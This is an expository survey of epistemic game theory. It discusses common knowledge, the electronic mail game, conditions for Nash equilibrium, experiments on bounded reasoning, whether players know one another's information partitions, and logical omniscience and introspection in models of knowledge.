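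The objection has a harder version. To call Ann rational at a, we must compare yielding with daring, but she yields at every state in her cell, so none of those states shows what would have happened if she had dared. If we look for a state where she dares, we find c, where Bob yields and she gets 7. Yielding gives her only 4 on average, so it seems that she should have dared.

The mistake is that Ann has different information at c, where she knows that Bob will yield and so she dares. Daring at {a, b} would not give her this information. The right comparison keeps her probabilities for Bob's actions at {a, b} and changes only her own action, which gives an expected payoff of 3.5. The payoff for a crash comes from the game's payoff table, because no crash occurs in any state.

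Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, trace several paradoxes to the same mistake, which is to assume that a prediction about what players will do would still hold if one of them departed from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people argue that two players in identical positions will act alike, so each should cooperate, because then the other will too. But that they will act alike is a prediction about what both will in fact do, so a player who considers departing from it cannot assume that they would still act alike.

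This seems a satisfactory answer for games where everyone moves at once. But when players take turns, others see a departure and react to it. In the centipede game of Section 3, Alice is supposed to end the game at the first turn. If she passes instead, Bob has to decide whether she is still likely to be rational at the third turn, and a list of what everyone actually does and knows may not settle this. Artemov's version avoided the problem by assuming that the players are cautious. Dekel and Gul argue that common knowledge of rationality alone does not imply that Alice ends the game at once.

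### What must players know to reach a Nash equilibrium?

Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the weakest conditions on knowledge that lead to a Nash equilibrium. In their model, a state specifies each player's action, payoffs and beliefs about the other players, including beliefs about their beliefs. A player counts as knowing something if they give it probability 1. A player's conjecture is the probabilities they give to the others' actions.

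| What the players know | What is in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Each is rational, and knows their own payoffs and the others' actions | Their actions |
| Two players: each knows both players' payoffs and conjectures, and that both are rational | Their conjectures |
| Three or more: the same mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, plus a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures | Their conjectures |

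The first row holds almost by definition, because a rational player who knows what the others are doing picks the best reply. Players don't need to know anything about what the others know.

In the second row, Bob knows that Ann is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. So any action he thinks she might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture. In the same way, any action that Ann thinks Bob might choose is a best reply to his conjecture. The two conjectures together are therefore a Nash equilibrium. As an example of how someone could know another person's conjecture, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain.

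This is an equilibrium in expectations, so it does not determine what the players do. In chicken, if Ann and Bob each think the other will yield with probability 2/3, their conjectures are in equilibrium, but both may still dare and get nothing.

With three players, finitely many levels of knowledge are not enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, with the players renamed, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails on a coin. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they don't. Cath can take a sure 2, or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so the gamble is worth 1.5 and Cath takes the sure 2. In the example, all three players are rational, share a prior and know one another's conjectures, yet Cath thinks the probability of a match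 is 3/4. The gamble is then worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it.

Cath agrees that Ann and Bob are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and differs only in thinking that their choices are connected. Whichever side Ann shows, she gives a match probability 1/2, while Cath gives it 3/4. If both probabilities were common knowledge, the agreement theorem would require them to be equal. Aumann and Brandenburger note that similar examples exist for any finite level of mutual knowledge.

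### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 is the best-known case in which a prediction depends on very high levels of knowledge. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) presents it with two generals, here called Ann and Bob, who must each decide whether to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. A general who does not attack gets 0.

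If it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium. But only Ann learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, her computer sends a message to Bob's, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

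We can write a state as a pair of numbers, with Ann's messages first. The possible states are (0, 0), where the enemy is strong, then (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The cells overlap like the bricks in a wall:

- Ann: {(0, 0)}, {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, {(2, 1), (2, 2)}, …
- Bob: {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, {(1, 1), (2, 1)}, …

Rubinstein's argument starts at (0, 0) and works along the row:

1. At (0, 0) Ann knows that the enemy is strong and does not attack.
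2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message got lost. The former is a hundred times as likely, so he does not attack.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message, either it got lost or Bob's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because the reply can get lost only if her message arrived. So the odds are slightly against Bob's having her message, and without it he does not attack. Even if he were sure to attack after receiving it, attacking would cost her about 0.5 on average. She does not attack.
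4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, either it got lost or Ann's second message did. He makes the same calculation as Ann and does not attack, and so on for every number of messages.

So neither general ever attacks. With these numbers, 100 messages are sent on average when the enemy is weak. After 100 messages, the enemy's weakness is mutual knowledge up to level 99, but the prediction is the same as if Bob had heard nothing.

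Rubinstein found this hard to believe, and suggested that people don't reason by mathematical induction as the theory assumes. Liang mentions another view, that even many messages don't come close to common knowledge. If messages never got lost, the only possible states would be a strong enemy and a weak enemy with endless confirmations, and both generals could tell them apart. With even the slightest chance of loss, the generals' cells overlap as described above.

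Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different standard of closeness to common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it at least probability p, everyone gives at least probability p to everyone's doing so, and so on. By this standard the generals remain far from common knowledge however many messages the computers send. For the enemy's weakness to be common p-belief, there must be a set of states, excluding (0, 0), to which both generals give at least probability p whenever the true state is in it. Any such set has a first state in the row, and at that state one general thinks the true state is more likely to be the one before, which is outside the set. So p must be below 1/2, but attacking makes sense only for a general who is at least 2/3 sure that the other will attack.

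The way messages travel can matter more than the number of levels of knowledge. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can coordinate if messages rarely fail. Suppose a mediator who learns that the enemy is weak sends one message to each general, and each message gets lost with probability 1/100. A general who receives the message is 99% sure that the other has too, so with the payoffs above, both can attack. Neither general knows that the other knows the enemy is weak, yet they coordinate better than generals whose computers have exchanged a hundred messages.

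### Three ways to fail in the laboratory

When people depart from these predictions, the cause could be faulty knowledge, limited reasoning about others, or payoffs that the model gets wrong. Milgrom and Stokey's bet helps to tell them apart, because Ann needs a different amount of reasoning in each of her cells:

| Ann's cell | What she must work out to refuse |
|---|---|
| {5} | A good harvest is unlikely |
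| {1, 2} | Bob refuses at 1, because he uses his own information |
| {3, 4} | Bob refuses at 4, because he expects her to refuse at 5 |

If Ann refuses only at {5}, she uses her own information but does not think about Bob's. If she also refuses at {1, 2}, she reasons one step further. Accepting at {5} needs a different explanation, because she can see that the odds are bad without thinking about Bob. She may have misunderstood her information, so her knowledge is faulty, or she may enjoy betting, so her payoffs include more than money. An experimenter could check by asking for her probability of a good harvest. If she answers 1/5 and bets anyway, she has not misunderstood her information.

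Ann loses nothing by accepting at {5} if Bob refuses there. Accepting is therefore only weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than refusing and sometimes worse, whereas a strictly dominated action is worse whatever the others do. Common knowledge of rationality justifies repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions, but not weakly dominated ones. *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (Søvik, 2009) therefore compared two betting games in which very similar steps of reasoning lead to not betting. Only one of them can be solved by deleting strictly dominated actions, and betting in that game is a clearer sign that rationality is not common knowledge.

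Limited reasoning has been the usual explanation for harmful bets, and loss aversion (disliking losses more than one likes equal gains) the usual explanation for turning down good ones. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, tested these explanations with negative-sum betting games, in which the players together lose money by betting. To illustrate, suppose that in the harvest bet the loser still pays a dollar but the winner gets only 40 cents. Even someone who ignores what Bob knows should now refuse in every cell, since a 2/3 chance of winning 40 cents does not make up for a 1/3 chance of losing a dollar. Loss aversion makes the bet even less attractive. Yet Erev and colleagues found a high rate of harmful betting in games where limited reasoning and loss aversion both imply that nobody bets. Limited reasoning about others can't explain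 these bets, so the remaining explanations are mistakes about one's own odds or some attraction to betting itself.

Strzalecki reports that in Colin Camerer's 2003 experiment on a variant of the electronic mail game, by contrast, people coordinated once they had received a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. Faulty knowledge or wrong payoffs alone would not obviously produce this trend. The trend suggests that people at first reason only a few steps, and that with practice they either reason further or learn to expect more caution from others.

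Strzalecki explains the initial success with a model in which each player has a level. Players at level 0 follow a simple habit, and everyone else responds to what they expect players at lower levels to do. Suppose that level-0 generals attack whenever they know the enemy is weak. At level 1, Ann cannot rely on her first message having arrived, so she waits for a confirmation. At higher levels, generals who expect such caution wait for more messages. If everyone expected an opponent exactly one level below them, the number of messages they required would keep rising with their level. But suppose everyone is at least 2/3 sure that the other is at one of the lowest few levels. Generals at those levels all attack after some number of messages, so a general at any level who knows that the other has seen that many will attack too. Strzalecki proves this under fairly general conditions, and the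 result still holds when a small share of players have unlimited reasoning.

This fits Camerer's first rounds better than his last. Strzalecki proposes using limited-reasoning models for people new to a game and equilibrium models for people who play it often. That seems sensible, though Strzalecki also notes that people behave differently in some similar coordination games and that limited-reasoning models predict poorly in some other settings.

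People who stop after a few steps of reasoning may be able to go further but doubt that others will. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, point out that researchers usually attribute departures from common belief in rationality to limited ability, and propose a way to test this. Doubt about others matters in the muddy children puzzle, which people play for money in experiments as the "dirty faces" game. If Ann and Bob are both muddy and Bob says no to the first question, Ann can infer that she is muddy only if she trusts that Bob would have worked out that he was muddy had her face been clean. If she doubts this, it is reasonable for her to say no again. Experimenters can replace the other players with computers and tell her that they reason perfectly. If she still says no, doubt about the other players is no longer a good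 explanation, and her own ability is more likely to be the limit.

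## Do the people in the model know one another's partitions?

An experimenter can tell people how the other players reason, but in the partition model Ann often knows what Bob knows without being told anything about him. Suppose the die from Section 1 shows three. Ann's hint leaves 3 and 4 as possibilities. Bob would hear "two or three" at 3 and "four" at 4, and both hints exclude a six. So Ann knows that Bob knows the die does not show six.

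She can work this out only if she knows how Bob's hints divide the numbers. If his hint told him only whether the number was odd or even, he could not rule out a six when the die shows four, so Ann could not know that he had ruled it out. The same problem arises at every higher level. For Bob to know what Ann knows about his knowledge, he seems to need to know her partition, and also that she knows his. Common knowledge of anything would then require common knowledge of the partitions. Section 1 stipulated that Ann and Bob know how each other's hints work, but the definition of the operator K contains no such condition.

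### Aumann's answers

Aumann's 1976 answer, mentioned in Section 2, was that a full description of a state settles the partitions. If Ann is unsure which hints Bob receives, the six states are not full descriptions, and the model needs more states to represent her doubt about his partition as uncertainty about the state. If she thinks Bob may get either his four hints or the odd-or-even hint, we need twelve states, one for each combination of a number and a system of hints. When the die shows three, Ann's cell contains four of these states, 3 and 4 with each system of hints. In one of them, 4 with the odd-or-even hint, Bob cannot exclude a six, so Ann no longer knows that Bob knows the die does not show six.

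The same question arises for the partitions of the twelve states, and Ann may have further doubts that require more states. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, objects that there is no limit to how many splits this may take. The objection narrows the use of Aumann's argument without refuting it. The argument can justify a very large model in which the states settle everything, but not the six states of the die example, where the modeler chose to leave out Ann's possible doubts.

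In 1987 Aumann treated the partitions as only a code book for looking up what each state's label means. The label "4" is short for a long description, which includes the fact that Bob has heard "four". Ann can use the code book to learn what each label stands for, but not which label applies, so knowing Bob's partition does not inform her about Bob in the way that knowing his hint would. Aumann called common knowledge of the partitions "not an assumption, but a 'theorem', a tautology".

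By 1999 Aumann had built the descriptions of states out of formulas, and this changed the answer. To "know" Bob's operator k_Bob, Ann only has to know what the words "Bob knows" mean. The operator turns "it will snow tomorrow" into "Bob knows that it will snow tomorrow", and Ann can understand this without knowing whether Bob has heard the forecast. If she did not understand it, she could not consider formulas about Bob's knowledge. Since the formulas in the states determine the cells, Aumann concluded that everyone also knows everyone's partition.

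Moscati objects that this kind of "knowing" has no formal definition, which Aumann concedes in a footnote, and that it would be of little use to a player in a game. The second objection seems misplaced, because Aumann did not offer this kind of knowing as a substitute for knowing what Bob knows.

Moscati defends Aumann's conclusion more simply. The operator K applies to sets of states, so it gives the same result for any two descriptions of the same set. "The die shows four or less" and "Bob knows that the die does not show six" both describe {1, 2, 3, 4}, so in the model anyone who knows one knows the other, with no further assumption about partitions. Moscati grants that real knowledge is different, since someone can know that 17 × 3 is not prime without knowing that 51 is not prime. But the assumption still seems to be needed when the model is applied to a real person. K describes a real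 Ann only if she can see that the two descriptions fit the same states, and she can't see that without knowing Bob's hints.

The answer also depends on what Ann is supposed to know. Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, proposes a formal test that can be applied within a model. The test uses the function that gives, for each state, everything Bob knows there. Ann is certain of this function if she knows its value at every state, so that whenever Bob knows something, she knows that he does, and whenever he does not, she knows that too. If whatever people know is true, a whole group can pass this test only if they all know exactly the same things, because whatever Bob knows, Ann knows that he knows and therefore knows herself, and the same holds the other way round.

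Ann and Bob fail this test, as people with different information always will. But Ann can know what Bob would hear in each case without knowing what he has heard. That knowledge comes from a different feature of the model, which Fukuda also describes. At every state, Bob knows that the die does not show six if and only if the die shows four or less, and people in the model know whatever holds at every state. Bob's partition is common knowledge because it is the same at every state.

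### Many partitions for the same formulas

Heifetz accepts Aumann's account of what it is to "know" an operator, but denies that it implies knowledge of the partitions. The formulas in a state determine which formulas Ann knows, but not which events she knows, because there are events that no formula expresses.

The electronic mail game from Section 5 provides an example. Suppose that a third general, Cath, knows how the computers work but sees neither the enemy nor the messages. She cannot tell any of the game's states apart. Every state has a finite number of messages, so the enemy's weakness is never common knowledge between Ann and Bob, and Cath knows this. But she does not know at which level common knowledge fails. To write down what she knows, we would need an infinite disjunction, the endless sentence "level one fails, or level two fails, or level three fails…".

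In the canonical model, Cath could not have this knowledge. Aumann remarked that to know an infinite disjunction there is to know some finite part of it. The reason is that derivations are finite:

1. Suppose that Cath knows no finite part of "f₁ or f₂ or f₃…". Then, however many of these formulas we take, what she knows is consistent with all of them being false.
2. A contradiction can use only finitely many formulas. So what she knows is also consistent with the whole infinite sequence being false.
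3. This list extends to a state. The state contains everything Cath knows, so it lies in her cell, and every one of the formulas is false there. She therefore does not know the disjunction.

Cath's cell in the canonical model thus contains an extra state, in which the weakness is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, as if the messages had gone on forever. Cath would know exactly the same formulas whether or not she excluded this state.

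Heifetz proved that this freedom is enormous even with two people and a single letter x. His proof uses the sequences of zeros and ones from Section 2, in which each 0 after the first digit of Ann's sequence means that she cannot see the digit one place earlier in Bob's.

1. Take a cell in which infinitely many of Ann's digits are 0. Infinitely many of Bob's digits are then hidden from her, and her cell contains every way of filling them in.
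2. Split the cell according to whether the hidden digits eventually stop changing, so that from some point on they are all 0 or all 1. This is a *tail event*, meaning that no change to finitely many digits affects whether it obtains.
3. Ann still knows every formula she knew before, because each new cell lies inside the old one.
4. She does not come to know any other formula. If she did not know f, then f was false somewhere in the old cell. A formula is finite, so whether f holds there depends only on x and finitely many digits. Keep those, and change the later hidden digits. Making them all 0 gives a state in one new cell, and making them alternate between 0 and 1 gives a state in the other. Since f is false at both, Ann does not know f in either cell.

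Splitting such a cell doesn't change the truth of any formula, including formulas about what Bob knows about Ann. There are as many of these cells as there are real numbers, and we can split or keep each one independently. The same is true of Bob's cells. So the same lists of formulas fit as many pairs of partitions as there are sets of real numbers. This is more than the number of states, and it is the most pairs of partitions that a set of states this size can have.

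Aumann's partitions are the coarsest of these, since adding one state to any of their cells would change whether some formula is true. They are also the ones for which his remark about infinite disjunctions is true. After the split, when the hidden digits never stop changing, Ann knows that at least one of them is a 1, but she doesn't know this about any finite group of them.

Anyone who chooses Aumann's partitions therefore assumes that people get their knowledge in finite pieces. This is plausible for knowledge that comes from observation, and it resembles Samet's argument for finitely generated knowledge in Section 4. It is less plausible for Cath, who knows that some message was lost because she knows how the computers work, without having to observe infinitely many messages. The assumption is about people and does not follow from the meaning of "know."

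### Two ways to settle the partitions

The first level of a hierarchy of knowledge describes what Ann knows about the facts, the second describes what she knows about the facts and Bob's knowledge of them, and so on. Every formula belongs to some finite level. Heifetz's theorem shows that all the finite levels together do not always determine what Ann knows about the infinite sequence as a whole.

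One repair is to continue the hierarchy. Heifetz and Samet added transfinite levels, which come after all the finite ones. The first of these could record whether Cath excludes endless messages. Any partition model without duplicate states fits into a space of such extended descriptions, and within the part it occupies, the descriptions determine the partitions. Heifetz showed that adding these levels is essentially the same as allowing infinitely long "and" and "or" sentences in the language.

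The repair works for any one model, but no number of levels, however large, is enough for every model. For any fixed number of levels, the descriptions determine the partitions in only part of the space. So the regress that Aumann hoped to stop starts again among the infinite levels.

The other repair replaces knowledge with probabilities. Suppose Cath thinks that each message has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost. If the enemy is weak, the probability that the first 100 messages all arrive is 0.37, and for the first 1,000 it is about 0.00004. Probabilities are countably additive if the probability that one of an endless series of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. If Cath's are, her probabilities for finite numbers of messages determine her probability for endless messages, which is the limit of this sequence, zero.

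Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985), and later Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993), used this property to build a canonical model for probabilities, in which a person's hierarchy of beliefs determines their beliefs about everything else, including the other people's complete hierarchies. The result requires some technical conditions on the set of basic facts, but otherwise the model has the property Aumann wanted from the canonical model of knowledge.

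This makes Heifetz's problem less pressing for economics. Whether Cath excludes endless messages or gives them probability zero, her expected payoffs are the same, so she should bet the same way. The difference matters if we want the model to represent knowledge for its own sake.

### When the description is not common knowledge

An analyst usually starts from a description of a particular situation and wants only the states of the canonical model that fit it. Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, asks when these states form a partition model on their own. They do only if "Ann knows f" is in a state exactly when f holds in every remaining state of her cell.

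The description x fits two of the four states for one person and one letter in Section 2, one where Ann knows x and one where she does not. In the canonical model, her cell at the second state also contains a state where x is false, but the description removes that state. Now x holds everywhere in her cell, so by the rule for knowing she knows x, although the state contains "Ann does not know x". Of the fifteen ways to choose one or more of the four states, only seven give a partition model. They keep either both or neither of the states where Ann does not know whether x is true.

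Artemov proves that the states fitting a description form a partition model exactly when the description implies that it is itself common knowledge. Section 3 gave the same condition for attributing all of an analyst's conclusions to everyone.

In the muddy children puzzle, the rules are common knowledge, and the eight states that fit them make a good model. If we add that Ann and Bob are muddy and Cath is clean, only the state 110 fits. In a model with that state alone, all three children would know who is muddy. To represent their ignorance, we have to put back states that we know are not the actual one. Which ones depends on what the children consider possible and on what they think the others consider possible. Drawing the eight states and their cells therefore assumes that the rules are common knowledge. That assumption is part of this puzzle, but many stories do not include it.

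### When the axioms are not common knowledge

The axioms, like the partitions, hold at every state of a partition model, so they too are common knowledge. We might be confident that two people reason well, but much less confident that this is common knowledge between them. Lederman's thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* separates the truth of Aumann's assumptions from common knowledge of them by marking one state as the actual one and requiring the assumptions to hold only there. Relaxing any one of four assumptions in this way is enough to make the agreement theorem fail.

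Two people's disagreement can be common belief (the counterpart of common knowledge when beliefs may be false) even when neither believes anything false. Suppose there are two states, rain and no rain, with equal prior probability. Ann is certain that it is raining whatever the weather, and Bob has no information. If it is raining, all their beliefs are true. But Ann's probability for rain is 1 and Bob's is 1/2 at both states, so their disagreement is common belief. Bob has no reason to change his mind, because he thinks Ann would be just as certain of rain if it were dry.

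**People update correctly.** In another of Lederman's examples, with the names changed, there are six equally likely states and the event is {1, 6}. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so her posterior is always 1/3. Bob's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. In his first cell he correctly arrives at 1/2. In his second cell the correct posterior is 1/4, but he would wrongly give state 6 probability 1/2 and so say 1/2 again.

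Suppose the true state is 1. Both have updated correctly, and their posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2 are common knowledge. If Bob updated correctly everywhere, Ann could infer from his 1/2 that the state is 1 or 2, and she would agree with him. But she can infer nothing from his answer, because he would have given it at any state.

Lederman uses a model of seven states to support his point, mentioned in Section 4, that people may not know which prior they share. In the model, the two people have the same prior as each other at every state, and this is common knowledge, but the prior they share at states 1 to 4 differs from the one they share at states 5 to 7. It is also common knowledge that one of them gives a certain event a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/2.

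**People know what they know.** An eight-sided die decides what Clarisse sees. On six of its faces she sees one of several rectangles from a distance, and she cannot tell apart rectangles of nearly the same height and width. On the other two she sees a clearly written card that narrows the object down to two sizes. Her probability that the object has one of the extreme sizes is always 1/2, while that of Walter, who sees nothing, is always 5/8. When Clarisse sees a card, she knows what she knows and what she does not know. Even then they agree to disagree, because if she had seen a rectangle, she might have known something without knowing that she knew it.

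Lederman's examples weaken an argument against common priors that Morris and others have discussed. The argument is that people often disagree openly, which people with a common prior could not do, so their priors must differ. The examples leave open other explanations for the disagreement, and the weather example seems the most realistic. People who disagree often suspect each other of being certain for bad reasons, and suspicion alone may be enough for people with a common prior to disagree openly.

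### Is common knowledge of the partitions harmless?

If the only doubt is about who receives which information, assuming that people know one another's partitions seems harmless in principle, because adding states can represent the doubt. The assumption can still be wrong for a particular model. In the muddy children puzzle, the predictions changed when one child was blind, and they would change again if the others were unsure whether she was blind. A modeller who leaves out the states where she can see is assuming that everyone knows she is blind.

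Adding states does not let the model represent the doubts in Lederman's examples about false beliefs and about knowing what one knows. Every state in Aumann's canonical model contains the truth property, both introspection properties, and the formulas in which everyone knows that everyone satisfies them. No such state can represent Ann's suspicion that Bob is certain of something false. To represent it, we have to give up the partitions at some states, even if Bob's information satisfies all three properties at the actual state. Common knowledge that everybody has a partition is therefore a much stronger assumption than common knowledge of which partition each person has.

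Some predictions hold even when players are not certain how the other players' beliefs come about. Fukuda proves a version of the Section 5 result that common belief in rationality leads players to actions that survive repeated deletion. His version requires players to reason consistently and to be certain of their own strategies and beliefs, but not of how the others' beliefs come about.

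## How much logic and self-knowledge does the model assume?

In Lederman's examples, people suspect one another of reasoning badly, but an ordinary partition model doesn't allow for bad reasoning. Ann knows every tautology and every consequence of what she knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For any fact, she also knows whether she knows it.

### Chess and the definition of K

Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning has no idea whether White can force a win. In the partition model, they know the answer:

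1. The rules settle the question. They do not let a game go on forever, so we can work backwards from the final positions. A position with White to move is winning for White if some move leads to a winning position for White. With Black to move, it is winning for White if every move does. Working back in this way eventually gives a verdict on the opening position.
2. The rules are the same at every state, so the verdict is too. "White can force a win" holds either at all states or at none.
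3. If it holds at all states, every cell lies inside this event, so the person knows it. If it holds at none, its negation holds at all of them, and the person knows that instead.

The argument doesn't depend on how clever the person is. K gives the same result for any two descriptions of the same event (Section 6). If White can force a win, then "White can force a win" is the same event as "1 + 1 = 2", so in the model anyone who knows one knows the other.

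In the partition model, people also know every logical consequence of the facts they know. Many security systems rely on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. An eavesdropper in the model who knows the number also knows its factors, so Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, list security among the fields that need a different model.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues state the assumption openly. In one of their examples, Ann e-mails Bob about a dinner and he reads the message. An analyst can work out that Ann does not know that Bob knows about the dinner, because for all she knows he hasn't read it yet. They credit Bob with the same conclusion because "if we can deduce that, then Bob can as well".

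### How hard is it to work out what follows?

As Section 3 showed, a prediction follows from a description when no state makes the description true and the prediction false. If the description is a single formula, a computer can always settle whether it does. *Completeness and Complexity* reports how the effort grows with the length of the formula in the worst case:

| Language | Can this formula hold at some state? | Does it hold at every state? |
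|---|---|---|
| One person | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Two or more people | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The first row is the same as for ordinary logic with no mention of knowledge, because one person's knowledge never needs a large model. Suppose a formula about Ann holds at some state. Keep that state and, for each thing in the formula that she does not know there, one state in her cell where that thing is false. Discard the rest. The formula still holds, and the number of states left is at most the formula's length. A wrong prediction therefore always has a short counterexample, which is quick to check, but no method finds one quickly in every case unless P = NP.

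With two people, each state included for Ann may need further states to show what Bob does not know there, and those may need further states for Ann. A formula can therefore require exponentially many states. Deciding whether a formula can be true in some model is a PSPACE-complete problem, so it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time. If the language includes common knowledge, exponential time is provably unavoidable in the worst cases.

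These results describe worst cases, and the reasoning people need in daily life may be much easier. The muddy children puzzle with twenty children has over a million states, yet a short argument solves it. The results still show that no person or machine could meet the model's standard for every question.

### What information implies and what people think

A common defence is that K is meant to describe what a person's information implies, whether or not they have worked it out. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept K for this standard notion and used a separate symbol for *explicit* knowledge, which a person has in mind.

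On this reading, the chess example is not a problem for the model, because the rules imply an answer even though the beginner hasn't derived it. The reading also suits computer networks, where a processor "knows" whatever follows from its memory and the messages it has received.

Because the model assumes that people draw every conclusion their information supports, it is much more reliable about what they don't know than about what they do. If Ann's cell contains states both inside and outside an event, she can't work out whether the event occurred, however long she thinks. But if her cell lies inside the event, we can conclude only that she would know it occurred if she thought for long enough.

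Predictions about behaviour usually depend on what people actually conclude, not only on what their information implies. If the model describes only what information implies, the agreement theorem becomes a claim about the probabilities that Ann's and Bob's information supports, and they may announce quite different ones. Geanakoplos gives an example with prices. A shopper can easily add up the cost of a basket of goods, but it takes much longer to deduce what weather around the world must have produced those prices. In the partition model, nobody can do the first without the second. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem relies on traders making inferences of this sort from prices, so limiting the model to what information implies does not protect the theorem.

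### Judging a tree by eye

In a partition model, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, a property called positive introspection. This seems a more modest demand than knowing all of mathematics, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people often know things without knowing that they know them. If he is right, partitions do not describe people's knowledge.

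Williamson's main example is a person looking at a distant tree that is 2,000 centimetres tall. Nobody can judge such a height to the centimetre, so knowledge by eye needs a margin for error. If the tree is n + 1 centimetres tall, the person does not know that it isn't n centimetres tall. The person has thought about their eyesight and knows this principle. Now assume positive introspection.

1. The person knows that the tree is not 1 centimetre tall.
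2. By positive introspection, they know that they know this.
3. By the margin principle, they know that if the tree were 2 centimetres tall, they would not know that it isn't 1 centimetre tall.
4. From 2 and 3 they deduce that the tree is not 2 centimetres tall, so they know that too.
5. Another 1,998 rounds bring them to "the tree is not 2,000 centimetres tall". But it is, and nobody can know something false.

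Williamson gives up positive introspection. If the states are heights and the partition has at least two cells, then somewhere two neighbouring heights lie in different cells, and the person can tell apart trees of those heights even though they differ by only a centimetre. The only partition that respects the margin for error has a single cell, so the person knows nothing about the height.

Doubting that anyone would carry out 1,999 deductions does not help much, because each one is easy and a patient person could do them all. Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré reply that the argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. The margin principle concerns what people know by sight, but the person arrives at "not 2 centimetres" by reflection, so they cannot use the principle to go on to rule out 3.

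Robert Stalnaker defends introspection by comparing the person to a measuring instrument. If a gauge for measuring a tree's height is never off by more than 2 metres when it works normally, and it reads 20 metres, the person using it knows that the tree is between 18 and 22 metres tall. If a state includes the reading as well as the height, states with the same reading form a cell, and introspection holds. The drawback is that when the reading is 20 and the tree is exactly 22 metres tall, the person knows that the tree is not even a centimetre taller, with no margin for error. Stalnaker accepts this because if the tree were taller and the reading were the same, the gauge would not be working normally.

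This seems right for a gauge with a digital display. It is less convincing for eyesight, where the "reading" is an impression such as "about as tall as a house". Williamson argues that people's knowledge of their own impressions also needs a margin for error, so the same problem arises for that knowledge too.

We can also accept Williamson's view and ask which predictions still hold. Suppose the tree's height is a whole number of metres from 10 to 30, all equally likely, and the person can exclude every height except the true one and its neighbours. At 20 metres, they know that the height is between 19 and 21. They would not know this at 19 or at 21, so they assign a probability of only one in three to knowing it. Each further level of self-knowledge widens the range by a metre in both directions. They know that they know that the height is between 18 and 22, but for one level more the range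 must be 17 to 23.

The agreement theorem still holds for this person. The sets of heights they consider possible at 11, 14, 17 and so on up to 29 do not overlap, and together they cover all the heights. If the person's posterior for some event is the same at every height, adding up over these seven sets, as in Aumann's proof, shows that the posterior equals the prior. This argument depends on the heights forming a line. Lederman's Clarisse, who judges both the height and the width of a rectangle, can agree to disagree.

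### Letting people miss consequences

To predict what people with limited logic will do, we need a notion of knowledge that allows them to miss things. Halpern and Pucella compare four:

- **Lists.** Each state comes with a list of the formulas the person knows there, and the list may be anything. Samet's states, in which people need not know the tautologies, are similar.
- **Awareness.** Each state comes with a set of formulas that the person is aware of. They know a formula if it holds at every state they consider possible and is in this set.
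- **Algorithmic knowledge.** The person has a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each formula. They know the formula if the answer is "yes".
- **Impossible worlds.** The person may consider possible some worlds that break the laws of logic, where a tautology can be false. They know a formula if it holds at all the worlds they consider possible, including these.

All four let the chess beginner know the rules without knowing the verdict. Awareness does so rather awkwardly, because the beginner may well have wondered whether White can force a win. Leaving that sentence out of the awareness set gives the right result only if "aware" means something like "has worked out". (People who have never thought of a possibility at all raise a different problem.)

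Halpern and Pucella show that in all four approaches, without further restrictions, a person can know any finite set of formulas and nothing else. The proof for awareness uses a person who considers no state possible. Every formula then holds at all the states they consider possible, since there are none, so the awareness set alone determines what they know. As a result, none of the axioms of knowledge is valid any more. Only ordinary logic remains, with "Ann knows f" treated as a basic fact like "it is raining". Deciding what holds at every state becomes a problem of ordinary logic for any number of people, which is easier because we can no longer infer anything about what Ann knows from what else she knows.

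We can recover some predictions by adding restrictions. If at least one of the states the person considers possible must be logically possible, the things they know can never contradict each other. With the same restriction, a person in the impossible-worlds version who knows that they know x also knows x. The awareness version does not guarantee this, because the person may be aware of "I know x" but not of x.

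Algorithmic knowledge seems the most useful of the four for prediction, because the procedure is a testable hypothesis. For example, if a chess player finds every forced mate within three moves and answers "?" otherwise, we can predict which puzzles they will solve. Requiring the procedure to be sound, so that it answers "yes" only when the person's information implies the formula, also restores the truth property. The hard part is finding out what procedure people use, and the logic of knowledge doesn't help with that.

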